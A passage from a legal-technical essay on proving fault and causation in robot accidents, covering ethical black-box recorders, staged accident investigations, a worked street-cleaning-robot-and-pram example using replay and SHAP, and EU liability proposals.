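Five weeks after the vote, a robotics conference accepted a paper that proposed a recorder much like Parliament's. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist in Oxford, argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data on the robot's internal status. They thought it critical for discovering why and how a robot had caused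 an accident, and so for establishing who was responsible.

According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a record of a robot's internal states just before an accident would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it had made the wrong decision. The claim was about a robot with an ethical governor, a component that checks possible actions against ethical rules. It is reasonable if programmers wrote those rules, because each recorded state then has a known meaning. But a neural network's internal states are long lists of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning, so even a perfect recording would not explain the decision by itself.

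The draft technical standard *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out what a recorder should store for robots that interact with people. The fields include motor commands and actual positions, battery level, touch and infrared readings, sound, camera images, spoken or typed commands, and the state of the wireless connection. Each record carries a date, a time and a checksum that helps to show whether the data have changed since.

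The decision field matters most for explaining why a robot acted. It holds a four-digit code and, if the manufacturer wishes, a reason in words. In the draft standard's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and logs "obstacle detected". But this field is optional, as are all the fields for sensors and motors, and the manufacturer or operator chooses what the codes mean. A robot could therefore comply with the draft without recording any reason for its actions. The manufacturer's name and the contact details of a responsible person are compulsory, and an injured visitor may need those first.

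By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds. A care robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres in two seconds, so its whole collision with the visitor could happen between records. A manufacturer can choose a shorter interval.

When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) mentions 17 to 25 hours of data for an aircraft recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's. Neither would be enough for a dispute about three months of training. An ordinary hard disk could hold pictures from the whole period, since at the image size in the draft's example, one picture every ten seconds adds up to roughly 240 gigabytes in 90 days. Privacy is the greater difficulty, because the pictures would show the inside of an old man's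 home for three months.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. The draft does not specify who may read the record after an accident.

In 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, published a separate standard, 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft, describes measurable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Because the levels are testable, a buyer or a legislature could require a particular level instead of "transparency" in general. Buiten and colleagues point out that for litigation the emphasis is on records of how the developers worked, including quality management,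 audit trails and risk assessments.

### What investigators found in staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's groups tested the recorder in RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project that began in 2019. They first worked through a fictional case on paper. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, slips while reaching into a high cupboard. The robot does not raise the alarm, and a neighbour finds her on the floor. In the investigation, the log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. A cleaner testifies that the retirement complex had her wipe the robot with disinfectant, which may explain the bad data.

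The investigators would then draw a chart of causes and check each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. This closely resembles the "but for" test, which gives awkward results in a claim for the harm caused by the delay. With undamaged sensors the robot might have noticed the fall, but it could not have called anyone without a connection, so a claim against the complex over the disinfectant fails. With the back-up phone link that the investigators recommend, the robot could have called for help, but it might not have known that Rose had fallen, so the manufacturer can also dispute causation. Her best case is against whoever was responsible for the failed connection, but a log of dropped connections does not show who that was. Rose may still have trouble proving causation even though the facts are about as clear as an investigation could make them.

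The project then staged the case with volunteers and a real humanoid robot called Pepper. After a pilot in April 2022, Winfield reported that two investigators who knew nothing of the plot had correctly worked out the robot's role from the log, the scene and testimony that was "not always reliable". According to RoboTIPS, a different pair also succeeded in July. In a June 2023 scenario about a girl distressed over her robotic dog, investigators used the log to help trace the dog's misbehaviour. The causes included a software virus.

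*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the last exercise much more fully. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes on lifting alone until a box falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. The recorder was meant to store twelve values once a second: signals from muscle sensors on both arms, the resulting commands to the suit, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A fault kept the muscle data out of the log that day.

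Mike said Paul had used the suit's strength to push him, which Paul denied. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which supports Paul's account. But without the muscle data, the investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped.

They were much surer about Paul's own accident. The senior manager thought that Paul had been too upset to control the suit properly, but Paul remembered that it had stopped responding. At the moment of the accident every value in the log dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded that the suit had lost power. Winfield and colleagues call this evidence unambiguous, but they also recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal, because a row of zeros can mean that the recorder failed rather than the robot, a possibility that a manufacturer's lawyer would raise.

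Even if everyone accepted that the power had failed, Paul would not know whom to sue. His employer might have neglected the battery, or the manufacturer might have fitted a bad connector. In fact, the organisers had disconnected the power on purpose. Paul has a better argument, which needs hardly any data, that a suit that freezes under load whenever the power fails is dangerous whatever caused the failure. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to prevent this. The witnesses supplied facts that no sensor recorded, most importantly that Paul had ignored his manager and broken the company's safety rules by working unsupervised. A defendant would use these facts to argue that he was partly to blame for his injury.

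The investigators had trouble reading the log, and would have liked an exoskeleton expert on the team and software to plot or replay the data. In hindsight, they would have studied the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. They also warned that logs are persuasive and can mislead, because they record only part of what happened.

Witnesses can also miss things. In November 2020, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) held online interviews, reported in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, in which 22 volunteers without training in robotics or medicine played Rose's neighbour in a story illustrated with drawings. All of them heard during the story that Rose's robot could not connect to the internet. When asked immediately afterwards what they remembered, several did not mention the robot speaking or moving closer, even in answer to a direct question. People at a real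 accident might remember more, because drawings on a screen are easy to forget, or less, because they would be upset and would probably give their statements days later.

These exercises suggest that a simple log can correct or support testimony, but they don't show how much it adds. The published accounts describe no second team that tried to solve the same accident without the log. *New paper* (Winfield, 2024) reports that Carl Macrae led the investigations in all three main exercises. He is an authority on accident investigation, but he had also co-written the framework being tested. The organisers had planted causes that a log could reveal, such as a power cut. Pepper followed a predefined behaviour, and none of the investigators had to explain why a learned model had produced a harmful output.

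Such investigations are also difficult to use in a lawsuit. They are modelled on air-accident investigations, which aim to prevent the next accident. In their 2020 framework, Winfield and colleagues emphasise that investigators typically keep this work entirely separate from inquiries into blame or liability, so that staff will speak openly. In aviation, they add, nobody may use information from a major investigation to pursue legal claims. If robot investigations followed the same rule, Rose's lawyer could not simply rely on the findings, even though Winfield and Jirotka had presented the recorder as essential to establishing responsibility.

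The framework's proposed investigation team includes a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer, who can supply the logs and explain how the robot works. This is sensible for a safety investigation, but in a claim for damages the manufacturer would often be the defendant, so the claimant would need her own expert with the same access.

### Can people always understand the computations?

Parliament presumably wanted to know the reasons for a robot's decisions, but its demand for comprehensible computations, read literally, is easy to meet without giving them. A neural network works by additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, and an engineer can print out every one. Each line would make sense, but nobody would learn from the printout why the care robot had sped up.

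Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such reasons by studying how the internal parts of a trained network produce its output. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a robotics workshop paper, considers how useful their methods are for robot foundation models, the large trained models that now control some robots. It concludes that the methods reveal which concepts a model encodes, but not which of its components caused a malfunction.

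A claimant needs to show what caused the harm. If an expert found the part of the care robot's network that responds to people, that would be evidence against a claim that the robot could not recognise people at all. It would not show that this part failed in the hallway, or that the robot would have stopped if the part had worked.

The problem is harder for robots than for language models, because each movement changes what the robot senses next. A small error at one end of the hallway puts the robot slightly off course, so its camera records a different scene, which affects its next decision. By the time the robot reaches the visitor, the error that led to the harm may have occurred many decisions earlier. To apply the "but for" test, the expert would have to change the suspect component and replay the whole encounter, including how the visitor would have reacted.

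Manufacturers have this problem too. The paper is mainly about repair, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents and take corrective action. Retraining an entire model is expensive and may not remove the fault, so manufacturers have good reason to find out which component to fix.

A robot might instead explain its behaviour in words. *On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when robots that can describe their own behaviour in detail act as witnesses to an accident. Such an account would be easy for a judge to follow, but it could be wrong. Buiten and colleagues warn that an explanation generated by an opaque system may itself be inaccurate. The same doubt applies to the reasoning that some AI models write out as they work.

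Manufacturers could also build robots whose decisions are easier to reconstruct. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that stops unexpectedly, causing a worker to collide with it. Investigators cannot determine why its neural network issued the stop command. The paper proposes a framework called TRACE, which builds audit requirements into the robot's decision process instead of extracting an explanation from an opaque model. This approach is closer to what Parliament asked of designers. But if the robot still relies on a learned vision system to identify what is in front of it, the record may show only that the robot stopped for an obstacle, not why the vision system detected one that wasn't there.

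The worker might not need that last step. If the log shows that the robot stopped suddenly in a busy aisle with nothing in front of it, he has good evidence that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

If the "always" in paragraph 12 describes what is technically possible, it is still wrong for large learned models at the end of 2026. It makes more sense as a condition of sale that would bar anyone from marketing a robot whose important decisions people cannot reconstruct. Such a rule would exclude many of the most capable systems. Parliament also wanted its rules not to affect research and innovation in robotics, but it never said which aim should take priority.

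## A cleaning robot hits a pram: what an expert could prove with full access

A fleet of street-cleaning robots works in a pedestrian zone while one employee watches several of them from a control centre. A colourful pram stands in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, and the person minding the baby is looking into a shop window. One of the robots does not recognise the pram as an obstacle and drives into it, damaging the pram and slightly injuring the baby.

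Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who worked with the Commission's justice department, invented this accident and two others, involving a delivery drone and a classroom robot. They assume the best conditions for a claimant, in which the defendant cooperates and an expert sees the technical documents, training data and logs. They also chose accidents in which the victim has no contract with the defendants and cannot rely on insurance or strict liability. The cases are therefore a good test of how much full access helps a claimant, though they can't show how often real claims fail.

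### Possible causes and defendants

The simplest possibility is that the camera software mistook the pram for part of the banner. But vandals could have put printed stickers on the banner to confuse the software, someone could have blinded or jammed the sensors, or an intruder could have taken over the robot through its wireless connection.

A missed detection may also result from a human decision. Vision software commonly gives each possible object a confidence score and reports an obstacle only if the score reaches a threshold. In one variant of the case, earlier software reported so many nonexistent obstacles that the robots left parts of the streets dirty. The supplier raised the threshold in an update, and the pram, which blended into the banner, scored below it.

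In another variant, the supplier was slow to release a fix for a known flaw. The fix could have combined the camera with distance sensors, which would have detected the pram as a solid object. Or the supplier released the fix in time, but the operator failed to install it. The employee in the control centre may have been inattentive, or their screen may have been badly designed and given no warning.

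The baby's family could sue the robot's manufacturer, the supplier of the vision software, or the operator, which is either the city or a company working for it. They could also sue the vandals or hackers, if anyone can find them.

According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, an expert could prove part of what happened. If the robot keeps a list of detected objects and the pram isn't on it, she can prove that the software missed the pram, though not why. If the raw camera images look normal, she can rule out jamming. The robot then drove straight on, as expected after a missed detection, and a court might accept all this as prima facie evidence. But the pram may have had no brake on and rolled into the robot's path. The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to show a clear causal link between a specific input and the harmful output.

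That is too gloomy for at least one of their own variants, the raised threshold, which they mention but don't work through.

### Replaying the collision with the old threshold

Suppose the log shows that the software first gave the pram a score of 0.62 when the robot was four metres away, and that the update had raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The robot was moving at one metre per second and needed one metre to stop. (All the numbers in the pram example are invented.)

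The expert first feeds the recorded sensor data through the exact version of the software that was running that day. The pram should score 0.62 again and stay off the list. If it doesn't, she can't rely on her copy. She then sets the threshold back to 0.5 and changes nothing else. Now 0.62 is enough, the pram goes on the list, and the robot stops about three metres short of it. Because the pram was standing still, she doesn't have to guess how it would have moved once the robot braked.

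This applies the "but for" test almost literally, since the collision would not have happened with the old threshold. The expert doesn't need to understand how the neural network arrived at 0.62, so the network could be completely opaque, as long as it produces a score and the threshold is a separate setting.

The family would be unlikely to learn about that setting from a general description of the software. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, count threshold values among the details that such descriptions leave out and that can decide a case. They give the real example of FST, a US program that analyses DNA evidence. After a court ordered its source code to be disclosed, an audit found that the program left out some less informative parts of the DNA. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation, and the omission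 turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

But the threshold isn't the only cause of the collision. Suppose the expert replaces the banner in the images with a plain grey surface, and the same pram now scores 0.74.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patterned banner (score 0.62) | Robot stops | Robot hits the pram |
| Plain grey surface (score 0.74) | Robot stops | Robot stops |

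The collision needed both the update and the banner, so under the "but for" test both are causes. If the pattern was an ordinary advertisement, nobody did anything wrong by hanging it there. If it came from vandals' stickers, the vandals are liable too, but under article 8 of the old Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer whose defective product caused the damage still owes the victim the full amount.

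### What the replay leaves open

The replay does not prove that anyone was careless. Any threshold misses some real obstacles and reports some false ones, and the supplier had a legitimate reason to want fewer false ones. Whether 0.7 was a careless choice depends on what the supplier knew or should have found out. If its test report shows that the update made the robots miss one pram in 50 instead of one in 1,000, and the supplier released it anyway, the family has a strong case. If the supplier tested the update thoroughly on prams and found no difference, the case is weak, even though the update caused this collision.

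The replay also doesn't show which firm is responsible for the change. The supplier may have chosen 0.7, the manufacturer may have approved it, or the operator may have complained about dirty streets and picked the value from a menu. Messages, contracts and a record of who changed the setting could settle this. The best evidence about the employee would be a recording of the control-centre screen. If the screen showed no warning, a person watching a dozen robots could hardly have stopped this one in four seconds.

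Whether the robot was defective is a separate question. A court might well decide that people are entitled to expect a street-cleaning robot not to drive into a stationary pram. In that case, the family would not have to mention the threshold.

| What the family wants to prove | Useful evidence | Must someone explain the network? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software missed the pram | List of detected objects, camera images | No |
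| The update made the difference | Replay with the old threshold | No |
| The supplier was careless | Test reports, risk assessments, messages about the change | No |
| The operator was careless | Installation records, update notices, control-centre recordings | No |
| The robot was defective | The collision itself, the fleet's failure rate, tests of other designs | Usually not |
| Poor training data lowered the pram's score | Comparison with a retrained model | Often, at least to find out where to look |

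### A drone without a list of obstacles

The replay is easy because the cleaning robot's software has separate parts that pass a readable score between them. The delivery drone's software may have neither. In the drone case, a child hears the drone landing in the neighbouring garden and runs towards it. The drone fails to abort the landing, hits and seriously injures the child, and then crashes into a parked car.

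If the drone records a list of moving obstacles, the expert can check whether the list includes the child. If it does, the detection worked, and she can examine the planned path, the wind and the speed of each rotor to find out why the drone didn't avoid the collision. With all these data, she could reconstruct the accident.

But a single end-to-end model might run the whole drone, turning raw sensor data directly into rotor commands. An expert would then have no list to check and no threshold to restore. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect that an expert could find correlations between possible causes and the damage, but might not be able to establish which one caused it.

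She can still test the model from outside. If she erases the child from the recorded images and the rotor commands hardly change, the child's presence made almost no difference to how the drone flew. That would be strong evidence of a defect, but she still wouldn't know whether the model failed to detect the child at all or misjudged how fast the child was running. The family may not need to know this to sue the manufacturer of the whole drone, but without it a claim against the firm that labelled the training images would probably fail.

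The classroom robot helps autistic children practise social skills and adapts to each child. In one variant, it fails to detect a child with darker skin, hits the child and breaks the child's glasses. An expert could check the list of objects the robot detected and also test the software on many pictures of children with lighter and darker skin. A large difference in detection rates would be good evidence of a defect, but it would not prove that the robot missed this child because of skin colour.

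In another variant, a child spends so much free time with the robot over several months that they come to prefer it to people and develop a psychological disorder. The robot kept the child comfortable and engaged, as its designers intended, so there is no moment of failure to replay. The log could show how many hours they spent together and how the robot adapted, but a doctor would have to judge whether the child would have become ill without the robot.

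### Feature attribution

An expert might use feature attribution, a set of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs, to find out why the pram scored only 0.62. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who’s responsible?* (2022) gives the example of a system that misclassified a husky as a wolf. An explanation method showed that the system had relied on the snow in the background.

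One widely used method, SHAP, borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in a set S, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only those inputs. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain input i. φᵢ is the average change in the output when input i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

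This example uses only two inputs, the part of the image that shows the pram and the part that shows the banner. The expert removes a part by painting it grey. The software's score is 0.10 when both parts are grey, 0.10 when only the banner is visible, 0.74 when only the pram is visible and 0.62 when both are visible.

- The pram adds 0.64 if it comes first (0.74 − 0.10) and 0.52 if it comes second (0.62 − 0.10). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.58.
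- The banner adds nothing if it comes first (0.10 − 0.10) and takes away 0.12 if it comes second (0.62 − 0.74). Its Shapley value is −0.06.

The two values add up to 0.52, the difference between the real score and the score for an all-grey image. Without the banner, the pram scores 0.74, above the threshold of 0.7, and the robot stops. A lawyer could easily conclude instead that the banner made no difference, because adding back the 0.06 by which it seems to lower the score gives only 0.68. The Shapley value averages the banner's effect over different situations, including one with no pram, whereas the "but for" test changes one thing about what actually happened.

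Each run in the calculation is a small experiment on the model, so this version of the method measures causes within the model. Other versions fill in a missing input with values that usually accompany the remaining inputs, so an input can get credit just because it correlates with another. Neither kind shows whether a person's conduct caused the harm. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) also cites a 2024 proof that SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at inferring how sufficiently complex models behave.

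The results can also be unstable. Two inputs have only four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so programs usually run only a sample of them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that the explanations for one confident prediction against a credit applicant varied substantially when researchers repeated the same procedure.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found more stability in how the inputs ranked. Grouping numbers in the data into ranges left the model as accurate as before and hardly changed the ranking, and the top three inputs stayed the same. But the sizes of the attributions changed a great deal, in one method by up to 59 times its own random variation. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone who only wants to know the main reasons, but the sizes also matter in the pram case, because a few hundredths can put the score on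 the other side of the threshold.

Two further papers examine what happens to explanations when the model changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if a model's inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The most important input changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), even models that make the same predictions can have different attributions. These differences matter less in court when the expert can examine the one model that was running on the robot, but they become serious if the supplier has deleted it and offers a retrained one.

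Experts for the two sides may also use different methods and reach different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between them was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But it warns against reading too much into this, because many of the methods compute different quantities. The choice of grey paint matters too, because if the expert blurred the banner instead, the pram might score 0.68, and the robot would hit it with or without the pattern. The experts should agree on such choices before they run any tests, or each side can pick the ones that suit it.

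Someone who controls the model can manipulate the explanation. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* mentions research from 2020 in which changes to a model altered its SHAP explanations. Padovan, Martins and Reed (2022), in *Black is the new orange*, describe "fairwashing", in which a company shows an auditor a simplified stand-in that behaves better than the real model. They compare this with the software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests, and say no algorithm can detect fairwashing without human analysis. The expert's best protection is to take the software from the robot itself and run her own tests.

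Much of this research uses tables of data, such as credit applications, so these problems may be larger or smaller for a robot's camera. The expert can still use attribution to decide what to test. If it highlights the banner, she can replace the banner and see whether the result changes.

### Counterfactual explanations and ablation

A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have altered the output. The expert might find, for example, that the robot would have stopped if the pram had been red, the sun a little brighter or the banner plain. The expert can confirm each of these by running the software on an altered image, so they too are about causation within the model.

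There are usually many such changes, and most involve things that no defendant controls. A manufacturer might prefer the explanation in which the pram stands a metre further to the left. The smallest change may be a pattern of noise too faint to see, and an explanation based on it would be accurate about the model but would not help the court. To help the family, the change must be one that the defendant could and should have made, such as leaving the threshold at 0.5.

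In an ablation test, the expert switches off or replaces one part of the system and runs it again. She might restore the previous version of the vision software or disconnect a sensor. Together with replay, this is the most direct way to show that a part of the system caused the harm. The result can be misleading if she removes something from the middle of a network, because the remaining parts then receive signals that never occur in normal use, and the removal itself may cause the failure.

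Replay and ablation both require the version of the software that caused the harm. Cen and colleagues note that the developer may have updated or withdrawn it by the time of the lawsuit, so that nobody can examine it. If the system can give different outputs for identical inputs, the expert also has to repeat the test many times. If the robot stops in 990 of 1,000 runs with the old threshold and in none with the new one, causation is still clear. If it stops in only 600 runs with the old threshold, the evidence would probably satisfy an Irish court but not a German one.

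A supplier that won't hand over its model can sometimes let the expert query it instead. Cen and colleagues argue that query access, with enough computing power and the relevant logs, may yield as much information as access to the model's internal parts. This is true in the pram case, because the expert only has to run the software with two different settings.

The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) criticise after-the-fact explanations more fundamentally, calling the algorithms that produce them "insincere-by-design". The criticism applies to methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near the case in question and then explains the simple model. It does not apply to a replay, because the expert runs the software that was on the robot.

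### Three views of what courts need

Padovan and colleagues are the most optimistic about explanation methods. They argue that a court has to know what happened, how and why, and that explanation methods can now supply the "why". In their main example, a human driver deliberately swerves towards an automated car to see how it will react. The car changes lanes to avoid him and hits an innocent third party. Tyre marks and recorded data can show how the accident happened, but they write that only explanation methods can show why the software chose that lane and whether it had registered the third party. They conclude that courts can decide such cases under existing law unless and until legislatures make new rules.

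Their example doesn't support this very well. By their own analysis, the human driver is at fault, and a video of him swerving would be enough to prove it. Why the software acted as it did would matter only in a claim against the car's manufacturer, and even then the court could learn a lot from a simulation of the accident, which they also propose. In another of their examples, a door lock with face recognition opens for a burglar. They accept that this failure is obvious and that an English court would not need to know its cause.

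They also trusted LIME and Shapley values more than research as of 2026 justifies. Doubts had already spread by 2024, when Chung, Chung and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that even the best methods often gave erroneous, misleading or incomplete explanations. Chung and colleagues feared that legal requirements to explain AI would turn into box-ticking.

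Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell, three Australian researchers, put more weight on good experts than on any particular method. Their study, as summarised by Route Fifty, examines a case against the hotel-booking site Trivago. Australia's consumer regulator accused the company of misleading customers about room rates, and much depended on how its ranking algorithm chose the top offer. The court set disclosure rules that protected Trivago's trade secrets, and both sides called experts. Trivago had claimed that its system consistently gave customers the best price. The regulator's expert was able to show that it did not, even without full access to the system. In April 2022 the court imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million.

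Trivago is an encouraging precedent, but its facts were much easier to prove than those of the pram case. The regulator had to show how the algorithm behaved in general, which experts can establish from a large number of results, rather than explain one physical accident. It could also pay for experts, whose work the researchers expect to be expensive. An expert who spent 150 hours on the pram case at €200 an hour would charge €30,000, far more than the compensation for a slight injury and a pram. The damage to the pram may even fall below the old Product Liability Directive's minimum. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, report that few significant cases on automated decisions have reached Australian courts, with mixed success, and they count Trivago among the successes.

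Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell also point out that a manufacturer can be at fault without having foreseen exactly how the harm would occur. In the British case of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer did not have to predict what snails would do, but it did have to run a safe bottling process. Similarly, a supplier that could not have foreseen this pram and this banner may still have been careless if it tested its software badly. This weakens the defence that a learned system is unpredictable, and it makes test reports relevant evidence.

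Buiten and colleagues start from the legal elements of a claim rather than the methods. A claim against the manufacturer needs evidence, for example, that a sensor failed or that the system's training did not suit the place where it worked. A claim against the user may depend on whether the user could override the system. They doubt that a court always needs a detailed understanding of what happened, and they don't want producers to escape liability by saying "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know". In their view, a producer should have to explain how it dealt with the system's unpredictability.

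This approach fits the pram case best, because most of what the family has to prove does not depend on how the network works inside. Buiten and colleagues go further and suggest that a product might count as defective partly because a reasonable, more explainable design was available. The drone would be an obvious candidate if its manufacturer could have built it with a separate, readable obstacle detector. But the family still could not prove that this defect injured the child unless the more explainable drone would also have avoided the collision. It would make more sense to let the missing explanation count against the manufacturer as a matter of evidence.

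### When the evidence helps the defendant

Padovan and colleagues observe that an explanation can clear the defendant by showing that somebody else, or the claimant, was at fault. For example, the pram had no brake. If the laser scanner recorded it rolling into the robot's path half a metre ahead, the robot could not have stopped in time, even if the software had detected the pram at once. A claim based on the update would also fail if the pram had scored 0.42, because the robot would have hit it under either threshold.

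A manufacturer can also use tests from before the accident to show that it looked for foreseeable dangers and dealt with them. This is a good defence against an accusation of carelessness, but a weaker one against a claim that the product was defective, because that claim does not depend on carelessness.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect defendants to rerun the accident with slight changes. The manufacturer might prove that the same robot would have stopped in almost the same scene if the light had been slightly different. The drone's manufacturer might do the same with slightly different weather. Such a test supports the argument that nobody could have foreseen the failure. But the family can use the same result against the manufacturer, because a robot that notices a pram only in the right light does not seem very safe.

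The replay with the old threshold could hurt the family's case most, because it shows that the robot would have stopped with its original threshold. If the update came after the sale, the family's own expert has proved causation against the supplier, but she has also given the manufacturer the defence under the old Product Liability Directive that the defect probably did not exist at release.

The new Product Liability Directive treats updates differently and lets courts presume some facts that are too hard to prove. For an older robot, the family's lawyer should consider arguing that the design was already defective on delivery before asking for the replay. The robot had a laser scanner from the start, but its designers let it rely on the camera to recognise obstacles. The expert can test this argument by running the recorded laser data through an ordinary obstacle detector and checking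 whether it detects the pram.

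## The 2019 expert report and the Parliament's 2020 draft: making operators pay

The family in the pram case needed an expert because they had to prove carelessness or a defect. Two later proposals would have let them claim from whoever ran the robot without proving either. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, sixteen specialists advising the Commission, made the first in November 2019. The European Parliament made the second on 20 October 2020 in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, where it asked the Commission to propose a regulation (a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state) and supplied a full draft.

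### Why the operator

The Expert Group discussed at length whether strict liability should fall on a machine's manufacturer or on its owner, user or keeper. As machines take over from people, malfunctions will cause a larger share of accidents, and the manufacturer can usually prevent malfunctions most cheaply. But the owner decides when, where and why the machine runs, and benefits from it. If the manufacturer were liable, it would also pass its insurance costs on to the owner through a higher price.

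The experts chose to make the operator liable, but a system may have two operators. If a woman sends her driverless car to the shops, she is the frontend operator, because she decides on its use. The company that keeps updating the car's maps and software is the backend operator. Strict liability would fall on whichever of them has more control over the risk. An injured pedestrian could hardly work out which one that was, so the experts wanted legislatures to name the liable operator in advance. For driverless cars, this could be the company that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

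The experts wanted strict liability only for machines that can typically cause significant harm in places open to others, above all objects of a certain weight moving at a certain speed. They left out surgical and factory robots that stay in a confined space, because contracts or workers' compensation schemes protect the people there. Strict liability would therefore apply to the street-cleaning robot that hit the pram, but probably not to the care robot in the old man's hallway.

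The experts saw no need for Parliament's "electronic persons", because people and companies can be held liable for the harm that even a fully autonomous machine causes.

### When the log is missing

The Expert Group proposed a duty it called "logging by design" (findings 20 to 23). Manufacturers would have to build in a recorder if the recorded data are typically essential for establishing whether the machine's risk caused the harm. Logging would also have to be proportionate to its cost, to the danger and to its effect on other people's rights. It would clearly be proportionate in a driverless car, because crashes are frequent and severe and a recorder adds little to the price, but not in a talking doll, because the log would contain children's conversations.

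Unlike Parliament in 2017, the Expert Group proposed a consequence for missing records. If there is no log, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court would presume that the condition of liability she needed the log to prove is met, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

In the experts' example, two driverless cars, A's and B's, exchange data to settle which enters a lane first, and then collide. B is injured and sues A, who refuses to hand over her car's log. The court therefore presumes that A's car signalled B's car to go first and then went first itself. If A's car never logged such data, A has to pay B but can recover the money from the manufacturer.

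This removes the advantage of recording nothing or losing the record after an accident. But the presumption covers only what the log would have shown. If the street-cleaning company withheld its data, a court could presume that the software had missed the pram, but not that the supplier had tested the software badly, because no log of the collision would show that.

The rule also needs a standard for what a log must contain. A care robot that followed the draft standard for an ethical black box could have a complete log that contained no record of the collision, and the victim would get no presumption.

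The EU has since created a logging duty but has not settled this point. Article 12 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the duty, as amended, applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) finds the Act's approach to log content circular, because the Act leaves the content to a technical standard and the request for that standard refers back to the Act. The draft standard was in public enquiry until 20 August 2026.

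### Parliament's draft regulation

The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party group. The EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk AI systems* quotes his view that those who deploy self-driving cars or delivery drones should pay even when they are not at fault, like the owner of a car or a dangerous animal. In the May 2020 first draft, Voss (2020) left claims against manufacturers and hackers to existing law. He saw a gap only in claims against the person who uses the AI system, because victims would often be unable to prove that person's fault.

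Voss's draft covered only this person, whom it called the deployer. Parliament extended it to backend operators, unless the old Product Liability Directive already covered them, and made all operators jointly liable for the full amount. According to its summary, Parliament adopted the text by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, a far wider margin than in 2017.

A victim's rights would depend on whether the system was on a list of high-risk systems, separate from the AI Act's later list.

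| | Listed high-risk system | Any other AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability (article 4) | Presumed fault (article 8) |
| How the operator avoids liability | Force majeure, or a victim who is solely to blame | The same, or proof of due care |
| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property and for non-physical harm that causes economic loss (article 5) | National law |
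| Time to sue | Injury: 30 years. Property: 10 years from the damage or 30 from the operation that caused it, whichever ends first (article 7) | National law |
| Insurance | Compulsory (article 4) | Not required |

An operator of an unlisted system proves due care by showing that it chose a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and regularly installed all updates. In the pram case, installing the update that caused the collision could help the operator establish this defence. An operator that installed the new threshold promptly and monitored its robots attentively would owe the family nothing. The family could then claim only from the supplier or the manufacturer, and would need the proof those claims require. If an untraceable hacker had raised the threshold instead, the operator would have to pay under article 8(3).

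Parliament did improve the victim's position on evidence. Under article 8 of Voss's draft, the manufacturer had to help only the operator, who needed to prove that it had taken care. The adopted version also requires the manufacturer to give the victim information, but only "to the extent warranted by the significance of the claim", so a victim with a slight injury and a damaged pram may not receive much.

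The draft regulation does not require logging by design and creates no presumption when a log is missing. Parliament only asked the Commission to assess how an "investigating authority" could gain access to the data of high-risk systems.

### Four injured people and €2 million

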